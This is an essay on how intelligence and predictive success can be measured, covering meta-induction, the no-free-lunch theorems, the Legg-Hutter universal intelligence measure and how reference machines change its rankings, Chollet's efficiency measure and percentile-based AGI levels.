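Take-the-best and success-weighting, as used here, are forms of meta-induction, which projects the past success of prediction methods into the future. Schurz uses meta-induction to address a problem for ecological rationality. If every method works only in suitable environments, people need to know which environment they are in, and environments often change without anyone noticing. Todd and Gigerenzer recommend relying on recognition where it is right more than half the time. Schurz objects that people can usually find out how often it is right only afterwards, and that anyone with a better method should use that method.

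Schurz presents the problem as a dilemma. If a complete list of rules named the best method for every environment, following the list would be the best method everywhere, and there would be a universal standard of rationality. Mathematical results, including the no-free-lunch theorems, rule out such a list. But without fairly general rules for choosing, supporters of ecological rationality can't explain why people so often find a suitable method when their surroundings change. He proposes that people keep their local methods as a toolbox and use meta-induction to choose among them.

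Copying whoever has the best record is the simplest way to do this, but it can fail completely. Suppose A and B predict a series of yes-or-no events, and whoever is ahead always gets the next one wrong while the other gets it right. When they are level, A counts as ahead. In the first round the copier follows A and is wrong. B now leads, so the copier follows B and is wrong again, while A is right and draws level. If this pattern continues, A and B are each right half the time, but the copier is always wrong.

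Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, describes a version that avoids this trap. It predicts a weighted average of the available predictions, with these weights:

weight of a method = exp(*η* × its total score so far), where *η* = √(8 ln *m* ÷ (*n* + 1))

Here *m* is the number of methods and *n* is the number of rounds played. If two methods have 70 and 60 points after 99 rounds, *η* is about 0.24 and the leader gets 91% of the weight. If weights were proportional to success, the leader would get only 54%.

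When scores lie between 0 and 1, the average score of this version after *n* rounds with *m* methods falls short of the best method's by at most 1.77 × √(ln *m* ÷ *n*). With two methods, this limit is about 0.15 after 100 rounds and 0.015 after 10,000. The guarantee holds in every environment, even when the other forecasters try to deceive whoever follows them. It requires a convex loss, meaning that the average of two predictions never has a greater loss than the average of their losses.

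This is a strong result, but it concerns success relative to the methods a person has access to. Someone who combines the predictions of five poor forecasters is only guaranteed to do about as well as the best of them. Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, adds that people keep discovering new methods, so the guarantee should cover a growing collection. Schurz replies that it does, provided the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially.

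Take-the-best and success-weighting did well on the football matches because of how these particular people happened to tip. The theorem doesn't explain the result, because it covers neither method, and both can do worse than the best available forecaster in some environments. Even the version it does cover is guaranteed only to come within 0.12 of the best of 1,071 forecasters after 1,514 matches. Since the best person scored 0.554, this guarantees a score of only about 0.43, which is worse than tossing a coin.

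A copier's success also depends partly on others who think for themselves, just as the success of Wakeling and Bak's players depends partly on the other players. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a scoring rule that compares each forecaster's squared error with the group's average on each question and adds up the differences. Suppose two people give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13. Someone who copies the average forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of only 0.09, which beats the group's average, without knowing anything about the event. The more questions they copy, the more they gain. *Meta-Induction and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Thorn and Schurz, 2012) examines the worry that such imitation could spoil the independent judgement that makes crowds accurate.

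### Which predictions count

Even if everyone needs to predict, they don't all need to predict the same things. Suppose X is right about the weather 90% of the time and about prices 60% of the time, while Y is right 70% of the time about both. If 80% of a farmer's questions are about the weather and the rest are about prices, X answers 84% of them correctly and Y answers 70%. If only 20% of a trader's questions are about the weather and the rest are about prices, X answers 66% correctly and Y still answers 70%. The farmer and the trader both judge forecasters by the share of their questions answered correctly, but they rank X and Y differently.

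Under Schurz and Hertwig's rule, a method's targets depend on the purposes of all its users, so X can't declare after the fact that only the weather matters. They compare methods to a hammer, which isn't a bad tool just because it can't drill holes. But the ranking still depends on users' purposes. X leads as long as more than a third of all the questions are about the weather, so Y could overtake X if enough farmers gave up farming, even if neither forecaster changed. Similarly, the temperature of roast meat is a target only if enough people want to roast meat.

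The farmer and the trader can share a list of how accurate X and Y are on each subject. They disagree only about how much weight to give each subject. If a third forecaster were more accurate than both X and Y on every subject, the farmer and the trader would both rank that forecaster first, despite their different weights.

It can be hard to see which targets decide a ranking. *AI World Cup 2026* (2026), a test in which language models predict a football tournament, awards most of its points for the group stage. But the models' scores vary little there and much more in the knockout rounds, which can therefore decide most of the differences in rank. The paper suggests recalculating the table with equal weight for both phases, or without the bonus for naming the champion, to see whether the same models stay near the top. It recommends fixing these alternatives before the next tournament, so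 that nobody chooses them after seeing the results.

### How much an error costs

Monash University runs three competitions with different scoring rules. In the normal one, people just name the winner. In another, they give an expected winning margin and a standard deviation, which expresses how unsure they are. Monash University scores these forecasts with the following formula:

score = 9 + log₂(probability the forecast gave to the actual margin)

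Suppose two forecasters expect the same margin, but a cautious one gives a standard deviation of 40 points and a bold one gives 10. If the margin is exactly what they expected, the bold forecaster scores about 4.4 and the cautious one 2.4. If they are 40 points out, the bold forecaster scores −7.2 and the cautious one 1.6. They would tie in the normal competition because they name the same winner.

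Some scoring rules are plainly worse than others. *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* gives the example of an event that happens after one person put its probability at 0.9 and another at 0.1. A rule that gives credit only for exact predictions would treat both predictions as equally bad. Even among reasonable rules, some rankings will be less stable than that of the four reasoning systems. How much worse it is to be badly wrong than slightly wrong depends on what someone will do with the prediction.

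The formula also largely ignores effort. In 2014 Schurz described cognitive success as finding many relevant truths with little effort. In the later formula, effort lowers a method's success only when it is so great that the person can't produce a prediction. A method that takes a day can therefore score as well as one that takes a second. *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning* (2017) instead proposes that people learn to predict how well each strategy will perform and choose the one that best balances its benefits against the time and effort it takes. This requires deciding how much extra accuracy justifies an extra hour, and a surgeon in an emergency will decide differently from a historian.

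### Goals that accuracy may not serve

People want explanations as well as predictions. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm but doesn't explain it. Schurz and Hertwig reply that knowing causes is valuable because it lets us predict the results of our own actions. For example, someone who understands barometers knows that pushing the needle up won't prevent the storm. Schurz and Hertwig deliberately don't count explanations that only feel satisfying.

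Schurz regards placebo effects as the big exception to his argument. A person who expects a visit from someone they love is happy for the next hour, whether or not the visitor comes. He reports that mere belief in a sleeping pill accounts for more than half of a real pill's success, and that positive illusions can benefit health. In such cases, an accurate prediction can defeat the purpose of the person who makes it. For example, a patient who learns that their chances are poor may lose some of the benefit of hope.

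Schurz and Hertwig answer that these situations are rare and that it can be useful to understand them. A doctor who can predict which patients will respond to a placebo has useful knowledge, but it may help only as long as the patients don't share it. Schurz adds that comforting beliefs can become dogma, and that it is worth giving up their benefits for a scientific outlook. That may well be true for a society, but a dying patient who would rather keep an unfounded hope isn't mistaken about what serves their own goals.

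## Universal intelligence, a single measure over all computable environments

A measure based on prediction is a poor fit for a patient who prefers hope to accuracy. Universal intelligence instead measures reward, which can stand for anything an agent is trying to get. Its supporters also hope to settle how much each kind of problem should count. The farmer and the trader could weight questions by how often they faced them, but a measure for every possible agent needs weights that don't depend on anyone's occupation.

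The obvious choice is to give every possible problem the same weight. Unfortunately, every way of learning then gets the same score.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

Suppose that red, blue and black berries grow on an island, and that each kind is either safe or poisonous, so there are eight possible islands. A bird tries the red and blue berries, learns whether each is safe, and has to guess about the black ones. One bird, the copier, always guesses that the black berries are like the blue ones. Another, the contrarian, always guesses the opposite.

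| Red | Blue | Black | Copier | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | safe | right | wrong |
| safe | safe | poisonous | wrong | right |
| safe | poisonous | safe | wrong | right |
| safe | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong |
| poisonous | safe | safe | right | wrong |
| poisonous | safe | poisonous | wrong | right |
| poisonous | poisonous | safe | wrong | right |
| poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong |

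Both birds are right on four of the eight islands, and any other rule would do equally well. Whatever a bird learns from the red and blue berries, exactly two islands fit its findings, and they differ only in their black berries, so its guess is right on one and wrong on the other. There are four possible findings, which makes four right guesses in total.

In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give a similar example in which someone guesses each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 rules for guessing from the days before. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. All the rules therefore have the same average and the same spread of results.

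David Wolpert published the best-known general version for learning in 1996. Averaged over all possible situations, every learner is wrong half the time about yes-or-no cases it hasn't seen. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent, and that choosing the method that does best on spare data is no more justified than choosing the one that does worst. In 1997 he and William Macready proved a counterpart for search. Averaged over all possible ways of placing values in a finite set of boxes, every order of opening the boxes finds high values equally quickly, as long as no box is opened twice.

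Wolpert's theorem excludes cases the learner has already seen, where a good memory would help, and it need not hold if some mistakes are worse than others. Its main assumption is the equal weighting. If all eight islands are equally likely, whether each kind of berry is safe is like a separate toss of a fair coin, and the red and blue berries carry no information about the black ones. With a thousand kinds of berry, a bird that had found 999 of them safe would still have a 50% chance of being poisoned by the last. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore argue that the equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

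A small change in the weights is enough to make one bird do better than the other. Suppose the island where everything is safe and the island where everything is poisonous each have probability 0.2, and the other six have probability 0.1 each. The copier is now right with probability 0.6 and the contrarian with probability 0.4.

### Learning in a world with structure

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, so the no-free-lunch theorems may not limit machine learning in practice. A sequence drawn at random from all possible sequences would almost always look like noise. Fewer than one in 500 sequences of a given length have a description at least ten bits shorter than the sequence itself. But real data such as photographs and written English contain patterns that let a computer store them in much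 less space. A learner that prefers simple patterns can do well on such data, even though this preference would gain it nothing on average over all sequences.

This is an empirical claim about our world, inferred from problems we have already met. Someone who doubts that the past is a guide to the future will doubt this inference too. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prefer not to rely on a general assumption that the world suits learning. They point out that many standard algorithms need two inputs, the data and a model, which is the user's assumption about what patterns are possible. We can then prove that an algorithm makes good use of whatever model it gets. For example, choosing the pattern with the fewest errors on the data is better than choosing the one with the most.

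That proof doesn't show that the user has picked a good model. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) makes the same point about simplicity. A preference for simple patterns can be justified relative to a model, but no model has an absolute justification. Schurz's meta-induction has a guarantee that doesn't depend on such a model, but the guarantee holds only relative to the available methods. Anyone who wants a single score for all agents must therefore choose unequal weights for environments and justify the choice.

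### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal definition that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this precise, they describe an agent that acts and an environment that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

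Legg and Hutter then need to decide how to weigh early reward against later reward. Suppose one agent soon earns 0.9 on every turn, while another explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 on every turn. After 100 turns, the first agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer takes the lead after turn 640. To avoid choosing a turn at which to compare totals, Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. Environments that give most of their reward early favor the first agent, and those that give it later favor the explorer, so the choice between the two agents now depends on how the environments are weighted.

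Their measure of the intelligence of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ, meaning any that a program could simulate, including those that involve chance. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the full list would reproduce them. In the formula, each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment with a K of 10 has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a K of 20 has about one in a million.

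Legg and Hutter can't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They give simple ones more weight because they think that intelligent agents follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. A test-taker who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, even though the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those numbers and gives 58 next. Under this weighting, agents that expect simple patterns will earn more reward on average.

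The average matters because a sensible choice can turn out badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, handing over the note if the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will have learned to say yes, but the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Such luck adds little to a player's score, because in most simple games that begin this way, the answer that has earned rewards so far continues to earn them.

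A complex environment can be easy to succeed in. If every action earns the maximum reward, even an agent that does nothing performs perfectly, however complex the environment is. Legg and Hutter still weight environments by complexity, because an agent that applies Occam's razor compares descriptions of its environment, not the difficulty of succeeding in it.

Under this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can play only chess. A simple program that records which actions have led to reward, and usually repeats them, should score higher because it can exploit some regularity in almost any environment. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, scores highest. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No program can calculate K for every environment, so no computer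 can run AIXI exactly, and the formula defines intelligence without providing a test of it.

Legg and Hutter deliberately leave efficiency out of their measure. An agent that looked up its answers in an impossibly large table would score as well as one that worked them out. They argue that we don't usually judge intelligence relative to resources, since a rat that learned as well as a human wouldn't be more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. That is a reasonable use of the word "intelligence", but leaving out efficiency is also a choice of criterion, as it was for Schurz and Hertwig.

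### Why they call it unbiased

Designers of intelligence tests have to decide what mix of logic, language and visual puzzles to include, and their culture influences the choice. Legg and Hutter avoid this choice by including all computable environments. They also note that all the models of computation proposed so far can calculate the same things, which suggests that computation is not the product of any particular culture. They weight environments by program length rather than by the abilities humans value. They add that the no-free-lunch theorems don't apply, because those theorems assume equal weights.

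However, a program's length depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter measure it on a "reference machine", a universal Turing machine, which is an idealised computer that can run any program. There are infinitely many such machines, and a program that is short on one may be long on another. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) compares a machine based on the language Lisp with one based on Prolog. Lisp makes it easy to describe lists, so environments built from lists would have more weight. Prolog would give more weight to environments with logical rules.

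A standard theorem limits how much K can differ between two machines. If a program of *c* bits lets the second machine imitate the first, then no environment's K is more than *c* bits higher on the second machine than on the first. A few hundred extra bits hardly matter when compressing a very long file, but they matter here because a difference in K is an exponent. If *c* is 100, switching to the second machine can reduce an environment's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

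### How one bit can reverse a ranking

Suppose agents A and B earn the following rewards in two environments, and we ignore all the others.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Υ if K is 3 and 5 | Υ if K is 5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.055 | 0.125 |

When K is 3 for the first environment and 5 for the second, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. A's score is 0.9/8 + 0.1/32, or 0.116, and B's is 0.2/8 + 0.95/32, or 0.055. If we exchange the two values of K, B wins by 0.125 to 0.041, even though the agents and their rewards are the same. A wins whenever the first environment's program is at least one bit shorter, and B wins whenever the two programs are equally long.

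We can easily make this happen by changing the original machine, on which K is 3 for the first environment and 5 for the second, so that the one-bit program "0" runs the second environment. If a program starts with "1", the new machine runs the remaining bits as the original machine would. The new machine is still universal, because it can run everything the old one could with one extra bit. But K is now 4 for the first environment and 1 for the second, so B scores higher, 0.49 to 0.11.

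### What Leike and Hutter proved

Hutter himself helped show how serious the problem is. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove their results for a slightly wider class of environments, with later rewards counting for less. Their trick works for any policy (a rule for choosing actions) that a computer can follow.

1. They pick a policy, such as "do nothing", and a small number ε.
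2. They invent an environment that behaves like the original mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy. After the agent's first departure from it, the reward is zero for ever.
3. They give this environment a weight of 1/2 and multiply the weights of all the original environments by ε/2.

An obedient agent never gets evidence about whether it is in the invented environment, because it would see the same things either way. If it disobeys, its expected reward is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than 0.01 when ε is 0.01. Obeying is therefore the best choice as long as the policy's expected reward is above ε. Leike and Hutter call these weights a "dogmatic prior" because the threat of what they call hell keeps the agent following an arbitrary doctrine.

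They derive several results about the Legg-Hutter measure, all of which hold for any margin, however small:

- For any computable policy, there is a universal machine on which its score is within that margin of the highest possible. Doing nothing is one such policy.
- For any universal machine, there is a version of AIXI, built for a different machine, whose score on the first machine is within that margin of the lowest possible.
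- For any version of AIXI, there is a universal machine on which it scores within that margin of 0, while the best possible score is within the same margin of 1.

They also show that no policy dominates any other over all computable environments, whichever universal machine is used. If two agents ever act differently, some environment leads both to the first situation where they disagree, then gives one a reward of 1 forever and the other 0. Another environment does the opposite. Subject C in the first section beat A and B in all three environments, but no subject can do that across all computable environments. A universal machine can give nearly all the weight to either of the environments that separate the two agents, so some machine ranks them one way and another ranks them the other way.

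These proofs show that such machines exist, but they don't give a good reason to use them. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural. Reversing a ranking with a machine built for that purpose is like reversing a ranking of test scores by subtracting each person's number of correct answers from 100. But the proofs do refute the idea that the machine only has to be universal. To say that AIXI is more intelligent than an agent that does nothing, we also need a reason to reject the machines on which AIXI doesn't score higher.

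### Whether simple machines would agree

Legg and Hutter had already conceded in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. They suggested using only simple machines and expected, without offering a proof, that the choice among them would make little difference to measurements of highly intelligent agents that can deal with a wide range of environments.

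Their expectation is plausible for an agent that does well almost everywhere. If one agent earns at least 0.95 in every environment that has much weight on either machine, and another earns at most 0.9 in each of them, then moving weight among those environments can't reverse the agents' ranking. But no agent can do well everywhere. For example, suppose two environments each have a left door and a right door, and the agent chooses only once. In one environment, the left door gives a reward of 1 and the right gives nothing. In the other, the rewards are swapped. Programs for the two environments should be about equally long, but even a one-bit difference gives one environment twice the weight of the other, and the best choice depends on which has more weight.

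Legg and Veness think that very powerful agents like AIXI would score highly on any machine if they could first train on sample environments. Training would show the agent which door is usually the right one. But it would also adapt the agent to the machine used for the test, so a high score would partly result from the training.

It is also unclear how simple a machine would have to be. Leike and Hutter estimate how many extra bits it takes to translate programs between an ordinary machine and their dogmatic one. With an ε of 0.001, the ordinary machine's programs need only 10 more bits to run on the dogmatic machine. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends partly on the length of the favoured policy, and "do nothing" is a very short policy. They conclude that requiring short translations only moves the problem to choosing the machine we translate to and from.

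Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice. He imagined moving at random from machine to machine, favoring those that the current machine can imitate with a short program. The machines visited most often would have been the natural ones if the moves had settled into a stable pattern, but he found that no such pattern exists.

Even if Legg and Hutter are right about highly capable agents, their expectation does not cover agents that are good at some things and bad at others. They report that the order of their simple example agents was also not very sensitive to natural choices of machine, but each of those agents extends the one before it. For instance, a program that remembers its last two actions can earn rewards for alternating between "up" and "down", which a program without that memory can't. Comparing a person with a program is more like comparing A with B, because each may do better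 than the other in some environments.

### A test for programs

Legg and Veness turned the measure into a practical test for programs. They needed a language in which random symbols nearly always make a valid program, and chose BF, which has only eight symbols. They generated each environment's program by drawing random symbols until they drew the one that marks the end. Short programs come up more often this way, so simple environments get more weight without anyone having to calculate K.

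Each program worked as an environment that read the agent's recent actions and wrote a reward between −100 and +100, followed by an observation. Legg and Veness discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps in a turn. They also ran every program twice, once with the signs of its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

They tested six kinds of agent. The simplest acted at random, and the next, called Freq, ignored its observations and usually chose the action with the best average reward. Three were versions of Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each situation and corrects it after every reward. The most advanced was MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that builds a model of its environment and plans ahead. For every agent except MC-AIXI, which was slow to run, they sampled 10,000 programs per test.

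After 100,000 turns in each environment, the agents ranked as Legg and Veness had expected. From worst to best, they were random behaviour, Freq, the three versions of Q-learning, and MC-AIXI. With fewer turns, MC-AIXI no longer came first, but the others kept their order. MC-AIXI's complex model took longer to learn, so the ranking depended on how much experience the agents got, as it did for the flexible and simple methods that Gigerenzer and Brighton compared. Legg and Veness tried to modify MC-AIXI to do as well in shorter runs, but failed.

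They also varied the machine by changing the number of symbols on its tape from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, giving the agents longer observations, swapping the order of reward and observation, and allowing more calculation per turn. The results remained much the same. This supports Legg and Hutter's view that small changes to a simple machine don't matter much, but all these machines used the same language. A test in Lisp or Prolog would have shown more about how much the choice of language matters.

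Legg and Veness call dependence on the reference machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure, and count their result as a single data point in its favour. They take some hope from BF being the first and only machine they tried. The agents ranked in the expected order, but this is weak evidence that the test measures intelligence rather than skill at the kind of learning all these agents were designed for. Almost 40% of the programs sampled had ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness found that programs with fewer than five symbols made dull environments, while many with about 30 seemed incomprehensible to them.

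### Twenty people and Q-learning

In 2007 Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans would do especially well by their measure. Much of the brain specialises in handling information from human senses, and they thought some learning algorithms might compare well with people in unfamiliar environments. Insa Cabrera tried such a comparison in the master's thesis *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011), part of a project to design tests that could place people, animals and machines on the same scale.

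The test was a game in which the player moves between connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, follow a repeating pattern of moves. The player gains by sharing a cell with Good and loses by sharing one with Evil, so the best strategy is to predict where Good will go next. Rewards range from −1 to +1, and random moves earn 0 on average. A random process that favoured short patterns generated the cells and the patterns.

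Twenty doctoral students, researchers and professors took the test. Each played seven games, starting with 20 moves among three cells and ending with 80 moves among nine, making 350 moves in about 20 minutes. The screen showed coloured cells and abstract symbols, with green arrows or their opposites as rewards. The instructions told people to collect as much reward as possible and showed them their own symbol, but did not mention Good or Evil. Q-learning played the same 140 games separately.

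| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between reward and complexity | −0.26 | −0.44 |

The difference between the means was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.51), but this doesn't show that people and Q-learning are equally good at the game. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the reported statistics runs from a lead of about 0.05 for people to a lead of about 0.09 for Q-learning. Both did worse in games with more complex patterns. The correlation between complexity and score was stronger for Q-learning, so people might do better than it in harder games, but Insa Cabrera thought more data would be needed to tell.

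Q-learning had some help. Insa Cabrera chose its two settings by trying 400 combinations, each in 1,000 practice sessions. The algorithm also received a compact code showing which characters were in each cell, while people had to discover that the symbols, not the colours, mattered. In a questionnaire after the test, most participants said they did not understand how the games worked until about halfway through. Many found the colours distracting and the patterns hard to memorise, especially as the games with the longest patterns came last.

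Insa Cabrera doesn't believe that the scores reflect the real difference in intelligence between people and Q-learning. He thinks the test was not general enough, partly because he had simplified the original design so much. He mainly blames the weighting, because when simple environments are much more likely than complex ones, a test will almost never include situations that reward cooperation or applying earlier lessons to later problems. He regards both as important human strengths. He concludes that a test can work for people and for machines separately and still fail to place them on one scale.

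Legg and Veness have a narrower explanation. They suspect that the games contained simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. They also point out that Insa Cabrera and his colleagues generated their environments in a restricted way instead of running random programs on a universal machine. In their view, this makes the test quite different from the Legg-Hutter measure, so the result is weak evidence about how people would score on it.

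Insa Cabrera takes it for granted that humans are far more intelligent than Q-learning, and uses this to judge the test. This is reasonable up to a point, just as we would distrust a thermometer that showed the same temperature for ice and steam. But researchers who keep revising a test until people win can't cite the result as independent evidence that people are more intelligent. The test may be flawed, or people may be worse at learning in arbitrary environments than we tend to think. It is disputed whether human abilities are general in that sense. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it used only one kind of game and gave the players little time to learn it.

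### Attempts at repair

Insa Cabrera wants tests to adapt to the subject, so that a person doesn't have to spend hours on problems that are too easy for people before reaching difficult ones. He also supports a proposal to fill the environments with other learning agents, including algorithms that have already taken the test. A random program will almost never produce anything like a partner or a rival, but this method would provide them immediately. It would also make a subject's score depend on the other agents, as in Wakeling and Bak's game, so researchers would have to standardise them.

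Leike and Hutter discuss another repair, which is to change what counts as a good agent. AIXI can remain stuck with a bad prior because it explores too little. An agent called BayesExp explores more, and its average shortfall from the best achievable future reward shrinks to zero over time on any reference machine. But this shortfall is measured from the agent's current situation, so an agent that falls into a trap where no agent can get any reward also meets the standard. BayesExp also takes actions that it has good reason to think are very harmful or dangerous, so it would be a strange model of intelligence for a bird that has not yet tried the black berries.

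Michael Timothy Bennett goes further in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2024). He blames the problem on treating an agent as software separate from the hardware that interprets it, even though the same software can behave differently on different hardware. He instead describes the agent as part of its environment and argues that this allows objective claims about intelligence and sets an upper limit on it. This addresses the choice of machine, but we still have to decide how much each task matters to compare two agents that succeed at different tasks.

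Legg and Veness also suggest making the reference machine resemble the real world. It might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that the environments it generates most often are like those agents face. Such a machine would be hard to build, and they chose a very simple one for their first tests. A realistic machine would also defeat the original purpose of using program length, which was to avoid favouring any particular environment. An agent's score would then depend on how well it suits our world, and someone would have to decide which parts of that world to include, since a trading program and a tick deal with very different parts.

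## The range of human abilities as the reference

Supporters of the human-range view would include the parts of the world that people deal with, and would measure every system against human abilities.

One reason for this choice is that people care about the tasks involved, so a system's score helps them judge what it could do for them. Another is that humans are the best-studied example of a mind that can do many things. Psychologists have spent over a century testing human abilities and finding out which ones correlate.

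The two reasons don't always support the same tests. A test of what humans can do would leave out predicting when the next earthquake will strike, which people want to do but nobody can. It might include remembering an advertising jingle, which almost anyone can do but few people value.

### Learning from little experience

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, compares general intelligence with physical fitness. Someone who runs well will probably also swim and climb better than most people, so it makes sense to call them fit. But even the fittest person would die on the surface of Venus. Chollet thinks human minds are similar in that they can do much more than evolution selected them for, such as playing the piano, but are still highly specialised. For example, people easily find a short route through a few points on a map, but when they look for the longest route, they do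 worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

He concludes that measuring intelligence requires choosing a scope, the set of tasks that count, and that human tasks are the only scope we can meaningfully assess at present. Within that scope, he cares about how efficiently a system learns. A developer who knows the task in advance can make a program skilful by building in the answers or training it on unlimited data, but neither shows that the program can handle new tasks.

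Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", and adjusts it for three things. A system's priors are what it knows before it starts to learn a task. Its experience is the information it gets from practice. Generalisation difficulty is how much the test demands beyond what practice required:

generalisation difficulty = H(solution | practice solution) ÷ H(solution)

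H is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program. The practice solution is the shortest program that does as well as possible in practice, and the solution is the shortest one that does well enough in the test. H(solution | practice solution) is the number of bits needed to write the solution given the practice solution. If the solution takes 200 bits and the practice solution supplies all but 50 of them, the difficulty is 50/200, or 0.25. If the practice solution also passes the test, the difficulty is 0, because the task doesn't require the system to adapt.

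In simplified form, each task contributes the following to a system's score:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose Ana and Ben learn a card game with a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. Ana reaches a skill of 0.8 after 0.3 units of experience, so she scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3), or 1. Ben reaches 0.9 after 0.8 units, so he scores 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.8), or 0.5. Ben is the better player, but Ana gets twice his score. Legg and Hutter left efficiency out of their measure, and someone who shared their view would have no reason to mark Ben down for his extra practice.

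Whoever measures intelligence has to decide how much each task counts. Chollet says that to measure human-like intelligence, we should give no value to tasks that are irrelevant to human life. He also wants tests to rely only on what people probably know from birth about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. This rules out words, arrows and familiar games such as chess. A system with more built-in knowledge shouldn't take the test, because its score couldn't be compared with a person's.

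Chollet treats innate ways of learning differently, because he counts them as part of intelligence. He admits that the line between innate knowledge and innate ways of learning is unclear. For example, the brain's mechanism for finding its way around in two dimensions might be knowledge about space or a way of learning about it. It lowers a person's score only if we call it knowledge, because it then adds to their priors. The formula also shares a problem with Legg and Hutter's, since H depends on the programming language and no program can calculate it in every case.

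*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we ordinarily mean by the word. We can call an old judge intelligent without asking how quickly she learned the law. Chollet would probably not object, because he does not claim to have found the one true definition and wants his to be useful for designing tests.

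### Percentiles of skilled adults

A second version measures how well a system performs, regardless of how it learned. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scale for progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine with abilities about as broad as a human's. The scale starts at Level 0, for systems that are not AI, and continues as follows.

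| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Similar to an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person |

"Levels of AGI" rates narrow systems separately from general ones, and places Deep Blue at Level 4 as a narrow system. Shane Legg, who also helped design the universal intelligence measure, co-wrote the paper.

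The comparison is with skilled adults because, as Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?*, employers don't fill most jobs with people chosen at random. The choice of reference group can change a system's level. Suppose 10 of 1,000 adults can translate from Finnish to Portuguese, and a program translates better than five of them. The program is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, which makes it Competent. But it also translates better than the 990 who can't do it, so it is at the 99.5th percentile of all 1,000 adults, which makes it a Virtuoso.

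Percentiles also don't measure the size of a lead. A program that narrowly beats the best human chess player and one that beats him in every game are both at Level 5.

Breadth is harder to grade than performance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that Morris and colleagues want tasks with some social, economic or artistic value, and don't require physical skills. A general system must reach a given performance level on most such tasks, but they don't provide a fixed list. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, proposes five levels of generality to replace the choice between narrow and general. This would help to describe a system that does well on 40% of the tasks, though calculating that percentage still requires deciding how to count tasks.

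Morris and colleagues classed the leading chatbots of their time as Emerging AGI. According to Todd, they kept that rating in a 2025 update and did not consider any system to be Competent AGI.

### Ten domains and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed list. It defines AGI as AI that can at least match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its ten domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test results tend to go together in people. Most major tests of human intelligence now follow this theory. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

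They published scores for two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
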